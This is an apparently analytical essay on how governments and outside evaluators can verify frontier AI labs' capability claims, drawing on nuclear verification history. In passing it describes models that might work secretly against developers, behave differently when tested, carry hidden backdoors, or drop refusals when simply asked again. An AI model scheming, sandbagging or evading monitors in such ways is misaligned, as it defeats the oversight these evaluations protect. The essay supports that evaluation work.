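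OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The evaluators can see internal resources such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, but only as needed for each evaluation. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praised the choice of evaluators but argued that their access falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September.

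Apollo's agreement with OpenAI starts from claims to be checked, as the official's should. Six people from Apollo will spend four months checking, for example, whether OpenAI's training gave models a reason to work secretly against their developer, and whether monitoring would reveal it if they did. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not just because it dislikes a finding. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

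Employees also have to be willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But if employees believe it, they may tell Apollo less, regardless of what the agreement allows.

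### How much an audit can rule out

Deep access doesn't guarantee a reliable conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four levels of assurance, which describe how far readers can trust an audit of a whole company.

An audit with limited assurance takes a few weeks to a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The auditors query the model and mostly take the company's statements on trust. They could discover that the model writes working attack code under standard tests, but not that the company was hiding a more capable model. Moderate assurance takes months and perhaps $1 million or more. The auditors repeat some of the company's tests, so they could catch it reporting only the favourable ones, but they could still miss a sophisticated fraud.

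High assurance would require several years of continuous oversight, with access to every model and permission to investigate anything. Very high assurance would have to hold even if the company were trying to deceive its auditors, and might one day support a US-China agreement. Neither was feasible in January 2026. All the costs are loose estimates. By these standards, Apollo's four months at OpenAI could provide moderate assurance at most.

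An official should read an auditor's conclusion with these limits in mind. "We found no evidence of dangerous hacking ability" is much weaker reassurance after three weeks of queries than it would be after three years inside the company.

### A score without the attacks

Suppose an official works for a regulator outside the US and the EU. A developer claims that its restricted model can break into well-defended hospital networks without human help, and that it succeeded in 70% of the developer's tests. She wants to know whether the claim is roughly right, but she has no use for the attacks.

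Her country's cybersecurity agency could build 100 imitation hospital networks, plant a flaw in each, and hide a long random code on a protected machine. The model passes a test if it reports the code, which it could realistically obtain only by breaking in. A simple program can check the code, so nobody has to read the attack. The agency could add ten networks with the flaw removed. If the model succeeded on one of those, either somebody had interfered or the model had found a flaw the agency didn't know about.

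Outsiders would only need to query a version with reduced safeguards. The model could run on the developer's computers, so that the weights never left them, but in a section with no internet connection, closed to the developer's staff during the test. Until secure enclaves can handle the largest models, the two sides would need an independent host to supervise this, such as another country's AI security institute. The host would confirm which version it had tested and keep the records sealed in case of a dispute.

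The official would receive a score, the number of attempts and the amount of computing power used. These would reveal almost nothing about how to attack a hospital. Even a list of which of the 100 tests the model passed contains only about as much information as a dozen letters of text. Nuclear inspectors have looked for similar ways to confirm that a warhead is real without learning its design.

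If the model passed 62 of 100 tests, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points either way, so the result would be consistent with the developer's 70%. With 400 tests and the same pass rate, the range would narrow to 57% to 67%, and the official could conclude that the model does somewhat worse on networks like her country's than in the developer's tests. She should warn the hospitals in either case, since a model that breaks into more than half of them is dangerous enough to justify a warning.

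She could check the host by having it run the same tests on an open-weight model. Her agency could repeat the tests on its own computers and compare the scores. If the scores were very different, something would be wrong with the setup.

She would learn less from a low score, because a model can fail a test and still have the ability. The method therefore suits checking a developer's claim that its model is dangerous. To check a claim that a model is safe, she would need evaluators with deeper access who could look for hidden abilities.

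Hurel and colleagues left regulators out of their matrix, but a developer might be more nervous about a foreign regulator than about a private evaluator. It could reasonably fear that the regulator's government would pass useful attacks to its intelligence service. If the regulator asks only for a score, most of that worry goes away. This may also make export controls easier to satisfy, though the regulator's lawyers would have to check.

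If the developer still refused, she could stay near her starting estimate of the danger. This would follow *Frontier AI Auditing*, which recommends that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company denies access without adequate justification.

### How these arrangements fail

Developers usually choose their own examiners. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work and already had a joint business group with Accenture, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty may do excellent work, but it has more to lose from annoying Anthropic than METR does. The official can look for other contracts between the developer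 and the evaluator, and for evaluators that the developer dropped after a critical report. It would be better for someone else to choose the evaluator, as the Commission can when it appoints experts under Article 92.

Contracts can silence evaluators without outsiders noticing. Reuters saw one that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. To judge a risk, readers may need information that the developer considers a trade secret. If a report doesn't mention what the evaluators couldn't check or had to leave out, the official should ask whether they were free to mention it. She should also ask about evaluations that never led to a report.

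Evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests, but can't design new ones or repeat those that failed. A report that uses only standard tests and gives no margins of error was probably rushed. More time isn't always better, because the version evaluators test may differ a lot from the one the developer releases.

Even with more evaluators inside a company, they may still be unable to examine everything. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expected them to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. METR can still choose a few important questions and answer them well, but the official shouldn't assume it has looked into questions it doesn't mention.

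Access could also become concentrated among a few favoured evaluators, leaving officials elsewhere dependent on them instead of on a few developers. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and is the group AISI wanted to review its own incident. This probably reflects METR's competence, but if it has a blind spot, all of these reviews may share it. One proposal in the talks was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but with so few qualified groups it could leave some developers without a good evaluator.

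If the same names keep appearing and nobody new moves up to the higher tiers, that would be a warning sign. An experienced evaluator could help by subcontracting part of the work to a less experienced institute. A foreign institute might gain access this way long before a developer would accept it as the lead evaluator, and its staff would learn the methods by using them.

### Making access last

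None of the known ways for outsiders to secure access looks very durable. Outsiders have often gained special access because someone inside the company argued for them, but that person can leave, and a private assurance doesn't bind the company. The company could still change a published access policy, but outsiders would be able to see the change.

An institute will probably need to improve its security at some point, and doing so in advance would give the developer one less reason to refuse access. But better security wouldn't have qualified a research institute for Project Glasswing, which chose organisations based on the software they ran, or exempted it from the June ban, which was based on nationality. An institute would struggle to prepare for the next obstacle without knowing what it will be.

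Arrangements that embed evaluators with a developer may last longer, because both sides get used to working together and the developer would attract attention if it ended them. However, few evaluators will ever be embedded, and confidentiality agreements may prevent them from helping anyone else.

Bargaining power might be the most durable way for outsiders to secure access. A group of countries that owned large data centres could rent computing power to a developer on condition that their institutes could study its best models. This would be very expensive, and it would fail if the developer's government prohibited the access.

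An official who can't offer anything like that can still negotiate how access ends. She could ask for several months' notice, the right to finish tests already under way, and permission to publish the results. These terms would let the developer withdraw its model, but not use the withdrawal to suppress a finding it disliked.

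## Building expertise that needs no developer's permission

Access can end however well an official negotiates the terms for ending it, and some developers will never grant it. Her country then has only what its own people can do with models, computers and methods that nobody can take away.

### Open-weight models as stand-ins

An institute that downloads an open-weight model can keep it, whatever the developer or its government later decides. Its staff can examine the model's internals, retrain it, strip out its safeguards and repeat a test a year later on exactly the same model. Even the UK's AI Security Institute, which gets restricted models from developers, uses open ones for some of its safety research, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

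However, open models are weaker than the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A four-month lag can therefore correspond to a fairly large difference in ability.

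AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking, which matters more to an official worried about attacks on hospitals. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, and had them attack simulated networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

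Open models' lag behind closed ones may since have grown. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months for hacking, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't show a trend. But AISI warned that its own result didn't predict whether open models would match the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In an early test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found the Chinese model Kimi K3 significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models. Public tests may also understate the lag. *How far behind are open models* found that they did so by almost a factor of two compared with private tests.

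Testing open models is cheap. AISI estimated that one long attack on a simulated network would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese models, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5. A hundred attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost about $4,600, less than a month's pay for many engineers. Studying a large model's internals costs more, because the institute has to rent or buy the chips to run it. The Economist recommends that countries build data centres partly so that they can switch to open models if someone cuts off their access to closed ones, but a new data centre in Britain or India waits an average of three years for a grid connection.

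### What a weaker model can and cannot answer

| Question | Can an open model answer it? |
|---|---|
| Would our methods find a backdoor? | Yes, if one team hides a backdoor in an open model and another looks for it |
| Could someone using free tools break into our hospitals? | Yes, for the tools available today |
| How much does a larger budget improve a model's score? | Partly, since a stronger model may gain more from it |
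| Was a warning from last winter justified? | Often, once an open model has reached a similar level |
| Can the restricted model do something that no open model can? | No |
| Does the restricted model have a backdoor, or behave differently in tests? | No, however short the lag |

The fourth question may be the most valuable to the official. If a developer says in February that its new model could break into hospitals, she can wait for an open model with similar scores and have her engineers test it on imitation hospital networks. The results will come too late for her first decision but will help her judge the developer's next warning. They won't be conclusive, since models with similar scores can have different abilities. GLM-5.2, for example, matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks but did worse on a network.

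Other questions can only be answered with access to a frontier model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a test based on 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The test measures how far a model gets from triggering a flaw towards a working attack, and Kimi K3 couldn't reach the hardest levels. Someone with only Kimi K3 couldn't learn how a model behaves at those levels, or whether safeguards would stop it there.

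A failure by an open model is also hard to interpret. AISI's largest published example is a 32-step attack on a simulated company, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to stick to a long plan. If the problem was long-term planning, a restricted model with similar hacking skills might have got much further.

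Open models aren't entirely independent of the leading developers either. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American developers, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them, for example by training on American models' answers. If American companies stopped this, the stand-ins would get worse as well. Chinese companies could also stop publishing their models. Most still release their best models openly, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, but Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through an API. The institute would keep the models it had already downloaded, but they would slowly go out of date.

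### Whether to release the strongest models to everyone

If restricting models causes the gap in expertise, one remedy is to stop restricting them. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that powerful models should be open by default. Auditors and regulators could then look for hidden faults themselves, and businesses wouldn't have to rent an essential technology from a few companies. On this view, anyone who wants a restriction must show with some confidence that the risk is unacceptable and that no less burdensome measure would reduce it. Openness would remove the first cause of dependence on developers, except for outsiders who couldn't afford the computers to run the models.

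The objection to open models is that they would also give everyone the dangerous ability. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that nobody can recall a model after its release and that users can remove its safeguards by retraining it. Retraining is often unnecessary. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, told 80,000 Hours that if an open competitor were four months behind the Americans, American defenders would have only four months to prepare before every terrorist and hostile state had the same abilities.

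Supporters of open models answer that defenders can use them too. In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, as reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Papadatos, also quoted there, thought this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

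AI Frontiers' argument depends on its claim that even the best models gave criminals only "negligible advantages". That claim was easier to believe in August 2025 than after Mythos, and the confident evidence AI Frontiers asked for may now exist, at least for hacking. Its case for letting regulators inspect models is still sound, but a few dozen evaluators can do that without everyone else getting a copy. Özcan and colleagues would make openness depend on how safe each model has proved to be, and AI Frontiers accepts that governments could require outside evaluations before a release.

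The official can study models that are already public without first settling this dispute. Criminals have them too, so her institute's research adds little danger.

### An institute shared by several countries

A small country may struggle to keep even ten good evaluators busy and up to date. It could pool them with other countries', but whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026), written with Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil for Carnegie, sets out four scenarios that vary by how fast the best models improve and by the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best models and open or otherwise cheap ones.

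The scenarios concern countries' economic and political position in general, but they also suggest what an evaluation institute should build first.

| Progress | Frontier premium | Effect on outside evaluators | What to build first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | Open models reveal little about the newest ones, and skills go out of date quickly | Bargaining power, and a small team ready to use any access it wins |
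| Fast | Small | Open models are good stand-ins, but only briefly | Shared computers and automated tests that staff can rerun on each release |
| Slow | Large | Open models are poor stand-ins, but skills last | Long training posts and tests that an insider could run for them |
| Slow | Small | Outsiders can study nearly the best models without hurrying | National teams, with less need for a joint one |

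Winter-Levy and his co-authors call the first combination "Chokepoint World", where developers find ways to stop others from copying their models, and the US has the means and motive to restrict access. They advise middle powers, meaning countries with some influence but no leading developer, to look for parts of the AI supply chain that others can't do without. They think this would help in almost every future, and most in those that are worst for these countries. An institute gives a country much less influence over a developer than a monopoly on chipmaking machines does, but a country that wins access through such a monopoly still needs people who know how to use that access.

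Pooling evaluators is far cheaper than pooling the development of models. If ten countries split the cost of an institute the size of AISI, which has a budget of £66 million a year, each would pay £6.6 million a year. Reed reports Leicht's estimate that a group of allied democracies could build its own leading models for about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year, which is more than a thousand times AISI's annual budget. *Capability club*, from the European think tank ECFR, proposes that the EU and other middle powers share the costs of developing advanced AI, but The Economist thinks a state-backed attempt to catch up would be doomed.

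Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr propose something close to this, as summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They want middle powers to pool money for safety institutes, share testing facilities and report incidents through a common system. They would also require companies to accept testing and audits before selling in these countries' combined markets. Some private money is available for planning such work. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million in grants and named independent evaluation as one possible role for middle powers. That might pay for pilot projects, but it would fund an institute of AISI's size for only about six weeks.

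A shared institute could hold copies of open models, a private set of tests, imitation networks and the computers to run them all. Each member country might send two engineers for 18 months, then two more. After six years, each country would have trained eight engineers. If half of them had left for better-paid jobs in industry, the remaining four could check a report from the institute but probably couldn't replace the institute. The posts should overlap by a month or two so that each pair can teach the next.

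The exchange could also run the other way, with an experienced evaluator spending six months in a ministry to help its staff repeat one of the institute's tests on their own computers. Without something like this, members may start deferring to the institute instead of a developer. They would at least own the institute and be able to question its staff, but they still wouldn't know whether its tests were any good.

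Members will also disagree. One may want to publish a finding that embarrasses a developer while another is negotiating with the same developer over a data centre. They could avoid such disputes by agreeing at the start that the institute's director decides what to publish. The US might also object, depending on who joins. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* reports that the US State Department has said countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica, its AI supply chain group, if they take a substantive part in rival initiatives. Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organisation within weeks, and a former Kazakh diplomat called its position very precarious. An institute that only evaluates models may seem less threatening than a rival bloc, but the State Department's statement leaves the US to decide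 what counts as a rival.

### The edited copies of Iraq's weapons declaration

Countries without nuclear weapons have spent decades trying to judge claims about them. In November 2002 the UN Security Council's Resolution 1441 gave Iraq 30 days to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes in full. Iraq handed over about 12,000 pages on 7 December. Parts of the declaration might have helped someone build a weapon, so the Council had planned for inspectors to remove them before any of its 15 members saw it.

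The plan changed the next day, when the Council's president, Colombia's ambassador, announced that members with the expertise to assess the risk of proliferation could read the whole declaration immediately and help the inspectors edit it. In practice this meant the five permanent members, which all had nuclear weapons. The ten elected members received edited copies on 17 December.

This is much closer to the loop than anything in the Mythos case, because someone openly used expertise to decide who got access. The permanent members had that expertise because they had built nuclear weapons. The elected members lacked it largely because they had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build them. Preventing misuse was also a good reason to limit access, since the same treaty forbids nuclear powers to help other countries build a bomb. But the members already able to judge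 the evidence got it first and helped decide what everyone else could see.

The loop's last claim, that nobody effectively challenges the restriction, fits less well. Syria objected, and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, called the handling of the declaration unfortunate. The elected members could also draw on the expertise of the UN's inspectors and the International Atomic Energy Agency. On 7 March 2003 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that documents about Iraq buying uranium from Niger were not authentic. His staff had compared the documents' format and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government, a check that required no knowledge of how to build a bomb. Later that month the US, Britain and Spain gave up seeking a further resolution because they lacked the votes. The Council's members had been able to judge part of the evidence for themselves, but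 they could not stop the three countries from invading Iraq without the resolution.

### Seismologists from countries without the bomb

Nuclear powers once had most of the expertise on whether anyone could detect a secret underground nuclear test. In 1976, after a proposal from Sweden, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could cooperate to detect such tests. Scientists from states with and without nuclear weapons took part.

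Seismologists abroad could detect Soviet underground nuclear tests because an underground explosion shakes the ground in other countries, and does so differently from an earthquake. When an explosion and an earthquake send equally strong waves through the Earth's interior, the explosion usually produces weaker waves along the surface. A seismologist in Sweden could measure both kinds of wave without the Soviet Union's permission, and she had plenty of earthquakes to practice on every day.

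The group designed a worldwide network and tried it out in 1984, when 37 countries exchanged measurements for two months. Larger trials followed in 1991 and 1995. Governments had told the group not to judge whether such a network would be good enough to enforce a test ban, which kept a political argument out of the technical work. The test-ban treaty that opened for signature in 1996 included a monitoring network based on the group's work, and every member state receives the network's data. In October 2006 the network detected North Korea's first nuclear test, although the test was small and the treaty was not in force.

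Building this expertise took 20 years, and insiders helped. The US paid for a large seismic station in Norway that opened in 1971, and Norwegians learned by running it. Help from insiders doesn't have to create lasting dependence if outsiders learn to do the work themselves.

### Britain and Norway dismantle a pretend warhead

Norway was one of the ten elected members in 2002. In 2007 it began working with Britain on how a country without nuclear weapons could check that another country had dismantled one. The two countries reported on the project in a working paper for the 2010 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

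In a 2009 exercise, Britain and Norway swapped roles. Norway played Torland, a fictional nuclear power, and Britain played inspectors from Luvania, a fictional country without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead. The inspectors tracked it through the dismantling process with seals, cameras and radiation measurements, while their hosts tried to protect Torland's secrets. British officials learned how frustrating an inspection can be, and Norwegians learned why a host might refuse a reasonable request.

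The two countries also jointly designed an "information barrier", an instrument that measures the radiation from a closed container but shows inspectors only a green or red light, not the measurements. The host could rig an instrument it supplied to show green, and the inspectors could supply one that secretly stored the data. Designing it together let each side check for the trick it was worried about. Another problem was that seals and cameras can show that nobody has opened a container, but not that it ever held a warhead.

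### Comparing warheads without learning what is inside

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston worked out how an inspector could confirm that two warheads are the same without learning anything about their design.

1. A host has two cups and says that they hold the same number of marbles, but won't say how many. In fact each holds 37.
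2. The host secretly puts 63 marbles into each of two buckets, so that a cup and a bucket together make 100.
3. The inspector chooses which bucket goes with which cup.
4. The host pours each cup into its bucket, and the inspector counts 100 marbles both times.

The inspector hasn't learned the number 37, because an honest host would have made the total 100 whatever the cups held. But if a cheating host's cups held 37 and 30, the host would need buckets of 63 and 70 to make both totals 100, and the inspector might pair them the wrong way round and count 107 and 93. The cheat has a 50% chance of going undetected once, and about a 3% chance five times in a row.

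The host fires neutrons through each warhead at a bank of detectors. More neutrons get through some parts than others, which would normally produce a picture of the design. To prevent this, the host secretly gives each detector a starting count, like the marbles in the buckets, that is low where it expects many neutrons and high where it expects few. If the warhead is genuine, every detector ends up with the same total, give or take some random variation, and the picture is blank. If someone has replaced part of the warhead with another metal, the totals no longer match. The inspector again chooses which detectors go with which warhead.

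The detectors contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they have no electronics to tamper with. Glaser and his colleagues tested the idea in computer simulations, and in 2016 a team that included two of them made it work with arrangements of metal cubes. Counting bubbles doesn't require security clearance, so an inspector from any country could do it. She would still need one warhead she knew to be real, perhaps picked at random from missiles on duty, because two identical fakes would also match.

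### Where the comparison fails

A warhead has a stable physical signature, because the amount of plutonium in it barely changes from day to day and doesn't depend on the inspector's skill. But what an AI model can do may change even when its weights stay the same, depending on its instructions, its tools and how much computing power it may use. AISI admitted that it had probably underestimated the open models slightly because it hadn't tried to get the most out of them. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test.

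The marble trick confirms that two things are the same, which is comparatively easy for AI models. A developer can publish a short code calculated from all of a model's weights, and changing even one weight would almost certainly change the code. An independent host with access to the weights could use the code to confirm that two copies are identical. Nobody needs an inspection to learn that a warhead can destroy a city, but with an AI model, the official mostly wants to know what it can do, and two identical copies could both have an ability that nobody has found.

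Copying also makes it hard to verify that a model is gone. Inspectors who watch a country dismantle a warhead know it has one fewer, but when they watch a developer delete a dangerous model, there may be another copy in a different building. An unused model also gives off no signal that a neighbouring country could detect, so there is no equivalent of the seismologist in Sweden until the model does something outside the company.

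The seismologists also had the advantage that explosions shook the ground in the same way throughout their 20 years of work. If an institute took that long to agree on a test for hacking, the models it set out to test would no longer be in use. Its members would do better to agree on how to choose and replace tests than on a permanent set.

The British and Norwegian exercise is easier to copy. One country's engineers could play the developer and train an open-weight model with a hidden backdoor, while another's play the inspectors and try to find it under agreed restrictions. Then they could swap roles. They would need only a public model, some rented chips and a few weeks. The engineers who hid the backdoor could confirm afterwards whether the inspectors had found it.
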